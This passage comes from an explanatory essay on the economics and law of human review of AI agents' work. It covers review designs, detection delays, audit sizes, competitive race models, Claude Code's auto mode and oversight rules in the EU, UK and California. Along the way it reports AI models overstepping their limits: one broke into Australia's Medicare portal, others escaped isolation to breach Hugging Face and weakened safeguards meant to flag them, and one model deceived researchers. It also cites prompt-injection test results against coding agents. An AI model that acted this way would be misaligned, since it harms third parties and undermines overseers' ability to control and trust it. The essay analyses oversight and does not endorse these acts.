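| Random audit | nothing | an auditor, then whoever can fix the agent | the failure rate stays unknown |

A *staging area* holds finished work where it can't affect anybody. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning, after the agent had worked until 5 a.m. Nobody was waiting during those seven hours, so leaving the agent alone used only computing power. The team gives agents this kind of overnight work when the agents can track their progress with a score, which reduces the need for human checks along the way. The engineer also has an agent review colleagues' code, but reads each review before it goes out.

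Staging is safe when reviewers fall behind, because staged work has no effect until someone reviews it. But the longer a pull request waits, the more likely it is that other developers have changed the code it was written for.

A *veto window* has the opposite default. Railway's deletions go ahead after 48 hours unless somebody objects. Approved changes from Meta's agents work the same way, with a shorter delay. How long the window should be depends on how quickly people notice problems. If they take 24 hours on average, and the chance of noticing a still-unnoticed problem is the same every hour, a 48-hour window catches about 86% of the mistakes that anyone would ever notice. A third day would raise this to 95%. It is worth adding if catching those extra mistakes prevents more harm than another day's delay causes.

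Banks use a veto window when they hold a suspicious payment before sending it. Suppose 2% of held payments are fraudulent, a typical one is for $3,000, and half of the victims notice the fraud during the hold. The hold then saves an average of $30 per payment, and is worth it if the delay costs customers less than that. But many victims believe the payment is genuine, and a hold without a phone call from the bank only postpones their loss.

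Some software teams apply a similar delay to *packages*, ready-made pieces of code by outside developers, and don't install a new version until it is about a week old. Unlike Railway's customers, these teams don't have to check anything themselves during the delay, because if an attacker has put something malicious in the new version, somebody else will probably find it first. If security companies and other users found half of the remaining malicious versions each day, only one in 128 would be left after seven days.

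But waiting a week also delays repairs for known security holes, so the team needs a way to let urgent ones through. If every team waited, nobody would be using the new versions during that week, and only the security companies would be left to find the bad ones.

### How much harm happens before anybody notices

In the designs that let work take effect at once, the harm depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed:

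exposure = harm rate × time to detection

Suppose the furniture company's agent develops a fault that gives one customer in 20 a double discount. At 18 quotes an hour and $4,000 per mistake, the fault costs $3,600 an hour. If the company takes a 40-hour working week to notice, it loses $144,000.

In *deferred review*, the clerk reads the quotes in batches after they have gone out. On average, a fault that starts at a random moment runs for half the time between batches. The average fault costs $14,400 if the clerk reads the quotes every evening and $72,000 if the clerk reads them every Friday afternoon. The clerk reads the same number of quotes either way, so daily review saves the company a lot of money for almost no extra work. But a busy clerk may postpone reviews that have no deadline, and the company won't immediately see that anything is wrong.

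A *gradual rollout* instead lowers the harm rate. The company could let a new version of its agent write a tenth of the quotes and keep the old version for the rest. If the clerk still reads the quotes every evening, the average fault costs $1,440.

A gradual rollout limits harm only if somebody checks the results on a schedule. If the company notices a fault only after three complaints, three customers have to complain whether the new version writes all the quotes or a tenth of them, and with a tenth the complaints take ten times as long to arrive. A rollout that widens automatically every week becomes a full release if nobody compares the results, while one that needs a person's approval to widen stays small. *Rollback*, returning to the old version, stops further harm quickly, but it doesn't withdraw quotes already sent.

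In *log monitoring*, a program reads the record of the agent's actions while the agent works and alerts somebody when an action looks wrong. This can shorten detection to minutes. OpenAI's targets for its own models are 30 minutes for an alert and 30 more for staff to make a decision. If the furniture company met those targets, the fault would cost it $3,600. At night or on a weekend, the decision may take much longer than the alert.

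Partnership on AI argues that the need for this kind of monitoring depends on what an agent can do, as well as on the stakes and reversibility. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in ways that a fixed workflow can't, and it may also be able to interfere with the monitoring. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. The deployer should therefore keep the log and the program that reads it where the agent can't change them.

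### The Medicare portal breach

A fast alert helps only if it reaches someone who can repair the damage. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It used the public reporting page to make the server run its instructions, without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

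Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's account and Guardian reporting, gives the dates.

| Event | Date | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | mid-August | about 58 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 |
| The agency reads the email | 11 September | 85 |
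| The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 15 September | 89 |
| The agency asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 |

OpenAI took about 58 days to detect the breach. It found the breach while reviewing earlier training and testing, prompted by a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This after-the-fact review had no schedule, so the time to detection depended on luck, and without the July incident the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

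Disclosure took about 26 more days. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but that it should have shared its first findings sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports the government's anger at the delay. A short warning in August would have let the agency take the page offline, and the details could have followed.

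Repair could hardly begin before the agency read the email on 11 September. OpenAI could stop its own model, but only the agency could close the hole in the agency's server, and until then anyone else who found the hole could use it. Even if OpenAI had detected the breach within 30 minutes, the agency would have heard nothing for almost four weeks if every other step had taken just as long. The email went unread for a day because agency staff checked that inbox only once a day, and the agency then took another 11 days to ask OpenAI for details.

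Slow disclosure also happens outside AI companies. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how quickly Services Australia tells the privacy regulator about its own data breaches. The agency reported 165 breaches over seven years, and it reported 117 of those at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI was faster, at 26 days, but the agency was reporting to a regulator, while only OpenAI could tell the victim.

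To shorten this kind of delay, a deployer can decide in advance who will tell an affected outsider, which address to use, and the minimum they need to know before sending the first message. This takes almost no effort and doesn't slow the AI's output.

### How many outputs to audit

A *random audit* would probably not have found the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had examined a random 1% of its models' runs, it would have had a 1% chance of picking the one with the breach. Random audits are better at measuring how often common faults occur.

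Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3,000. So after 3,000 outputs with no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Dividing three by the failure rate to be ruled out gives the approximate sample size needed.

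At three minutes per quote, the furniture company's clerk would need 150 hours to read 3,000 quotes, at a cost of $6,000. Reading 3,000 is enough only if none of them is bad and the clerk would catch any that were. If one is bad, the clerk has to read about 4,700 to reach the same conclusion. A careful clerk who catches 80% of bad quotes would need to read about 3,750 without finding a bad one, and the careless clerk who catches 13.6% would need to read about 22,000.

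Spot checks can't practically show that disasters are very rare. To show that fewer than one quote in 100,000 contains a ruinous contract term, the clerk would have to read 300,000 quotes without finding such a term, which would take about seven years of full-time work.

An audit's results also apply only to the agent that produced the sample. At 18 quotes an hour, the company's agent needs more than four working weeks to write 3,000 quotes. If the company installs a new model every month, the agent will have changed before the clerk finishes reading them.

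## Why competition pushes deployers to drop review

The break-even rule includes every loss that a mistake causes, but the deployer may pay only part of it. Suppose the furniture company's agent stops giving double discounts, which the company has to honour, and instead quotes for desks that don't fit the customer's office. One quote in 200 still contains a $4,000 mistake, but the company pays only 20% of the loss and the customer pays the rest. The expected loss is still $20 per quote, and the company's share is $4. A $5.30 check costs more than that, so the company drops it, even if the clerk would catch every mistake.

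A clerk who catches 80% of mistakes saves the company and its customers together $16 per quote, so the check is worth about $10.70 after costs. That figure is probably too low, because the costs include $3 of sales lost while quotes wait, and most customers who give up waiting buy their desks from a competitor. If all of them do, the competitor gains the $3 that the company loses, so the check costs $2.30 overall and is worth $13.70.

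The same split occurs with AI developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal hacking tests, got past their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, so OpenAI bore part of the harm. Hugging Face bore the rest, although it had no say in how OpenAI contained its models.

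### A game between two companies

Suppose a rival sells the same desks, uses a similar agent and also pays 20% of the cost of its mistakes. Each quote still earns $15 before any mistakes. A company that checks its quotes loses 80 cents to the remaining mistakes and spends $2.30 on the clerk and false alarms, which leaves $11.90. A company that doesn't check loses $4 to mistakes and keeps $11.

If both companies check, both are half an hour slower, so customers have no reason to switch. If only one checks, $3 of business per quote moves to the faster company. The table gives the first company's profit per quote, and the rival's is the same with the roles swapped.

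| | Rival checks | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | $11.90 | $8.90 |
| Company skips the check | $14.00 | $11.00 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $2.10 more by skipping the check. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and earn $11 each, although each would have earned $11.90 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Customers lose much more than either company, because their share of the loss rises from $3.20 to $16 per quote.

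The dilemma exists only if the companies pay between about 14% and 33% of the loss. Above 33%, each company would run the check regardless of what the other did. Below 14%, the check would cost the companies more than it saved them even if both ran it, so they would have no reason to agree on it. Removing the competitor wouldn't help then, because the problem is that other people bear most of the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides AI developers' incentive to race into impatience for profits, the risk each firm imposes on others, and the contest between the firms.

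Companies that compete month after month can sometimes both keep checking, because each can threaten to stop if the other does. A company that skips the check gains $2.10 per quote until its rival notices and responds, then loses 90 cents per quote from then on. If a company values each month's profit at 95% of the previous month's, the threat works as long as the rival notices within about six months. Furniture companies would notice sooner, because customers would mention how quickly the other quote arrived, but AI developers can hide much more from each other.

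### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

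Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the winner, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now wins with a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

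s = μ / (e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
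| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. More knowledge also raises it here, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows it must take risks to win.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that cutting safety always makes a team faster, the winner takes everything, and each team chooses only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster affects all firms equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this matters. Normally, waiting is worth more when a mistake would do more harm, as it was for the owner of the forest. But if a disaster would ruin a firm whether it won or lost the race, that harm is the same on both sides of the firm's comparison and cancels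 out.

*To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that developers who skip safety move faster but are the only ones who suffer if something goes wrong. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful, as the furniture company had when it paid for every mistake itself.

Most deployers are somewhere between these two models. An unchecked quote hurts the company and its customer but hardly affects the rival. Losing a sale is also very different from losing the race to a transformative technology, so the percentages in the table aren't estimates for a deployer's own work. But the incentive is similar, because skipping the check wins business while others bear part of the harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competing AI companies could cut safety work until even the winner barely gained from winning.

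### Rivals who can respond to each other

AI developers can change how cautious they are over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. As that lead grows, the chance of a disaster rises or stays the same.

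If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government intervention. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely because the firms give up less by waiting for the research.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also give the risk above which two equally advanced firms would both prefer a safe pace. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to match it would halve profit growth to 5%, so the firms gain from slowing down only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. At a 4% risk, they would prefer to race even if they could coordinate perfectly. The firms in the model count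 only their own lost profits, so this is again the gap between private and social cost, on a larger scale.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to what they learned. Real developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, although their model has only two firms, and both know exactly how large the risk is.

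In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. This policy might deter a rival that cares about shared risk from releasing such a system, but a rival that doesn't care could lower everyone's standards by lowering its own.

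### Why Claude Code stopped asking

Competition could lead deployers to drop review, as in these models, but so could other things. Claude Code is a useful test case. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Dropping manual review has a clear commercial attraction. Anthropic reports 25% more pull requests among business customers who adopted auto mode. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that kept approving actions by hand would produce 20% fewer pull requests than a competitor that didn't. However, teams that adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, and Chen and Stratton's November figures suggest that finished work rises much less than pull requests. If their ratio applied here, finished work would rise by about 10%, which a team in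 a competitive market would still find hard to ignore.

But many users had abandoned review before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The share of users who had written their own rules to skip prompts was growing by about one percentage point a week. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid the prompts. This looks more like impatience with a tedious task than a response to a rival, though some of those engineers were presumably rushing because their employers were in a hurry.

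Rivalry between vendors probably contributed as well. A coding agent that keeps interrupting its user is at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI's Codex already had an automated reviewer when an outside firm compared it with Anthropic's product in July. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier. But a company that wanted more people to use the safer setting would have done the same things, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered more.

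The change may also have made users safer. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them when asked and none when the checks are off. If a quarter of sessions have the checks off, users catch about 10% overall. If the other three quarters switch to a classifier that catches 89%, the overall rate rises to about 67%, even if the unchecked quarter stays unchecked. The true figures are uncertain for the same reasons as in Anthropic's tests, but the old default would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as it appeared to in order to match the new rate.

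The switch is poor evidence of a race to the bottom, because impatient users had already stopped doing much of the review, and what they still did caught little. The users most likely to be worse off are those who used to read every prompt carefully and now accept the new default without thinking about it.

### Pressure inside companies

Within a company, too, some people gain from speed while others bear the consequences of mistakes. A developer gets credit for a finished change this week, while the colleague on call deals with the fault next month. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as those for output volume, and that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it.

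There is little direct evidence that managers tell reviewers to hurry. Chen and Stratton's simulation of faster review suggests they have a strong motive to, but review can also disappear without an order. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. As teams went from little use of AI to heavy use, the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up, rather than to any decision to stop reviewing. Teams with disciplined practices were affected just as badly.

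If Osmani is right, a manager can weaken review simply by letting the agents' output grow. Limiting that output would protect review, but the company would be deliberately producing less than it could, while competitors might not limit theirs. A limit is therefore much harder to justify in a budget meeting than asking reviewers to do their best.

### A model held back for safety

Competition between the leading AI developers is especially intense, yet OpenAI has repeatedly delayed its own work. In August 2026, it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 28 September, it announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become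 more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

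OpenAI's delay shows that a company can wait despite competition, but OpenAI had unusually good reasons to do so. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, so it had new products to sell. A model that exceeds its instructions also harms the customers who pay for it, so OpenAI would have borne a larger share of the loss than if only strangers had suffered.

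Politicians had also made it riskier for AI companies to move fast. Senator Bernie Sanders had warned the companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down, and OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week later, according to TechSpot. The September announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Fudenberg and Koh also recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. A company that expects its competitors to slow down has less to lose by waiting. These circumstances make OpenAI's decision a weak test of what a company would do when it has a lot to lose by waiting and nobody is watching, though OpenAI's safety concerns may still have been sincere.

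### What a month's delay costs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. In one month it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21

If a developer made no progress for a month, its rivals' models would handle tasks about 21% longer than its own could, for example 24 hours instead of 20. The gap would be about 9% after two weeks, 30% after six weeks, and 78% after three months.

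Delaying the release of a finished model sets a developer back less than pausing training, as long as work on the next model continues. A developer that releases every model a month late is always a month behind, but the gap doesn't grow. Pausing training can delay every later model as well. OpenAI did both, and by 23 October its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how it would resume training with stronger defences.

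A lead in task length also doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. Many customers never give a model a 20-hour task, and some will wait a month if switching suppliers is difficult. METR's measure comes largely from software tasks, so the lead may matter less to a customer who mostly needs help writing letters.

The break-even rule also applies to whole models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs a developer $300 million in profit, and that the extra testing lowers the chance of a serious disaster from 5% to 2.5%. Ignoring what customers lose by waiting, the delay is worthwhile for society if the disaster would cost more than $12 billion. A developer that would pay only 20% of the damage would wait only if the disaster would cost more than $60 billion. If the disaster would cost between $12 billion and $60 billion, the developer releases a model it should have held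 back.

A delay would hurt each developer less if every developer had to wait. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. In the furniture companies' table, a shared rule would move both companies from $11 to $11.90.

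Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. This worry is reasonable. Requiring every quote to wait for a human clerk would protect customers from mistakes, but it would also keep out a newcomer whose program checks quotes better than a clerk, in two seconds. A rule that set the minimum share of mistakes companies must catch, and let each company choose its own method, would avoid this problem if someone could measure that share reliably.

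### When careful companies win

The two-company game assumes that customers care about speed and can't tell which company checks its quotes. If they could tell, the result could reverse. A checked quote saves the customer an expected $12.80, while checking leaves the company $2.10 worse off than a rival that doesn't check. If customers valued the check at a sixth or more of that $12.80, the careful company could charge $2.10 more for a checked quote and do as well as it would by skipping the check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues more broadly that competition drives progress and gives people choice.

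Any company can say it reviews its AI's work. Customers see the price and the delay immediately, but they may not discover a mistake until months later, and they may never learn how many were caught in review. Large customers are better placed because they can ask for evidence and control their own settings. Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to examine the change.

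A company that skips review may also spend more on repairs than it saves. In the Faros AI data that Osmani cites, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from little use of AI to heavy use. If a team used to have one incident per 100 pull requests, and each incident took 40 hours to fix, that rise would add about 97 hours of repair work per 100 pull requests. If extra review prevented the whole increase, the team could spend up to 58 more minutes reviewing each pull request and still save time.

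Chen and Stratton found no such rise in reported bugs, and Faros AI has a commercial interest in the problem, so the increase it reported may not be typical. The argument also applies only to losses that the company pays for itself. Even then, the company may learn of them too late, because the extra pull requests appear in this quarter's figures and some of the faults don't appear until next year.

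For other developers, dropping human review is sensible. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer working alone, who now ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans, runs an automated check before each merge, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani thinks this can work for someone without a large team or an old and complicated system, but warns that a team with many users would get very different results if it copied Chen. Competition does no harm when it removes a check that wasn't worth the delay, such as the careless clerk's.

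Competition can also improve the checks. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with hidden instructions, running each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded with the automated check | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

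Anthropic presents the comparison as a success for auto mode, but its models resisted almost all of the attacks even without auto mode. OpenAI's check made a bigger difference, stopping about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had also released a new version of its check by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Still, publishing such a comparison gives a vendor's rival a reason to improve.

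Faster and cheaper checks also weaken the pressure to drop them. Against a rival that skipped the clerk's check, the furniture company found it worth running only if the company paid at least 33% of the loss. Suppose a program caught the same 80% of mistakes almost instantly for ten cents a quote, with the same number of false alarms. The program would be worth running even if the company paid only 2.5% of the loss. Such a program may not exist for catching desks that don't fit the office, because someone still has to know the size of the room.

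## Laws and liability that make deployers wait

The two furniture companies skip a check that is worth doing because each pays only 20% of the loss its mistakes cause. A law can require them to check, or make them pay for more of the damage. If it requires a check, it also has to define what counts as one, because the careless clerk could otherwise comply just by reading every quote.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

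The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people by their faces, but not for an agent that writes furniture quotes. The Act's *Article 14* requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

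Neither article generally requires anyone to check an output before it takes effect, and neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. One person with a stop button overseeing many decisions could be enough if that suits the risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes deployers wait for human review in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exclude many of the most serious cases from the requirement.

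The Act's explanatory recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people who confirm a match, and says automatic logs of both confirmations could be sufficient. These logs don't show how many false matches the two people catch. If each independently catches 80%, together they catch 96%. If each catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, together they catch about 25%.

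None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

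### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right, generally, not to face a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. Article 22 doesn't mention that human's competence, time or workload.

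Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies may be tempted to add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. Adding a loan officer who almost always follows the score therefore doesn't take the scoring outside Article 22.

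*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of the article with a looser one, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Companies may now make most of their significant decisions this way, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender can therefore either have a person check each decision first or offer a review afterwards to anyone who asks.

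The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, has drafted guidance on what counts as "meaningful" involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anybody. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The draft sets no minimum time per case. The guidance was still not final in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming. Ministers can also define the term by regulation.

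The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision does not count if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

The ICO's rule against spot checks discourages deployers from sending only the riskiest cases to human reviewers, the approach that works best elsewhere. If a lender decides 1,000 applications a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing all of them takes 83 hours of staff time, while reviewing the riskiest 2% takes 100 minutes. But the other 980 decisions would then be solely automated and need the full set of safeguards. The lender could avoid those safeguards by having staff skim all 1,000 applications and calling the system "decision support". Skimming would also fail the ICO's test, but it is much harder to detect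 than having no reviewer at all.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that many organisations use such labels and infers that people are still involved in those decisions. In a survey it cites, 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and 67% said they do significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many errors the checks catch.

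### California's rule for health insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would not meet that standard.

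The ban on software decisions lists only denials, delays and changes, so it appears to let insurers approve care automatically. Requiring a doctor's review only for the listed decisions is sensible, because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Patients whose treatment is plainly justified also don't have to wait for a doctor to confirm it.

| Rule | Who reviews | What the reviewer must be able to do | Competence | Time or workload |
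|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | people the deployer appoints | understand, override and stop the system | required, but no set level | not specified |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | at least two people | separately confirm a match | required, but no set level | not specified |
| GDPR, Article 22 | a person at the company, on request | intervene in the decision | not specified | not specified |
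| UK test, with the draft guidance | a person involved in each decision | change the outcome before it takes effect | training in the system | not specified |
| SB 1120 | a licensed clinician | judge medical need from the patient's own case | licence and relevant expertise | no minimum review time |

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice from software, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

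The rules can then make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency criticized for its algorithm can reply that an official always makes the final decision. An official who misses an error takes the blame, although other people chose the system and set the workload. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

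Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval from a democratic body. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must do but rarely address whether they can do it.

The furniture company's figures support part of Green's argument. If a law forced the company to employ the careless clerk, each check would cost $5.30 and prevent only $2.72 of harm, and customers might trust the quotes more than they should.

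But human review sometimes works well, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial. A mandate also binds competitors, so a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. And if software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person needs a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, even if the reviewer would be bad at finding errors unprompted.

Green's strongest point is that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it. A legislature can respond by adding a test to the oversight mandate instead of repealing it. It can also address blame being shifted to the reviewer by making the deployer liable instead.

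### When volume exceeds the reviewers' capacity

A mandate that fixes a reviewer's duties but not their workload can fail simply because volume grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review then becomes nominal, meaning that approvals continue but nobody properly examines the work. If V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the time available, reviewers can examine everything carefully only if

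V × L ≤ C

Naito expects review to be nominal when the load stays above this limit, people or companies remain accountable for errors, capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit work, as at patent offices, courts and journals.

An insurer's doctor who works 40 hours a week and needs 15 minutes per case can review 160 cases a week. If software sends the doctor 800 cases and the insurer must decide them all that week, each case gets three minutes.

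Naito assumes the claim without testing it, but cites some evidence for it. When patent examiners had less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Chen and Stratton's code reviewers, however, took longer over each change as volume rose. This may be because code can wait, so overload lengthens the queue instead of weakening the review.

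Hiring helps less than one might expect if the load grows by a constant percentage. An office that uses half its capacity and whose load grows by 30% a year reaches full capacity in about 2.6 years, and doubling the staff adds another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate instead would make the original capacity last almost five years.

Naito therefore proposes to limit the load without judging the content of submissions. The institution caps its reviewers' hours, carries unfinished work over, and scores each submission by features anyone can count, such as pages and references. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. If a submission scores above a threshold or exceeds a person's allowance, an identified person must first spend time waiting. The wait could be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission with eight times the threshold score would require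 16 hours. Because a person must wait, nobody can use AI to get thousands of submissions through without spending that time.

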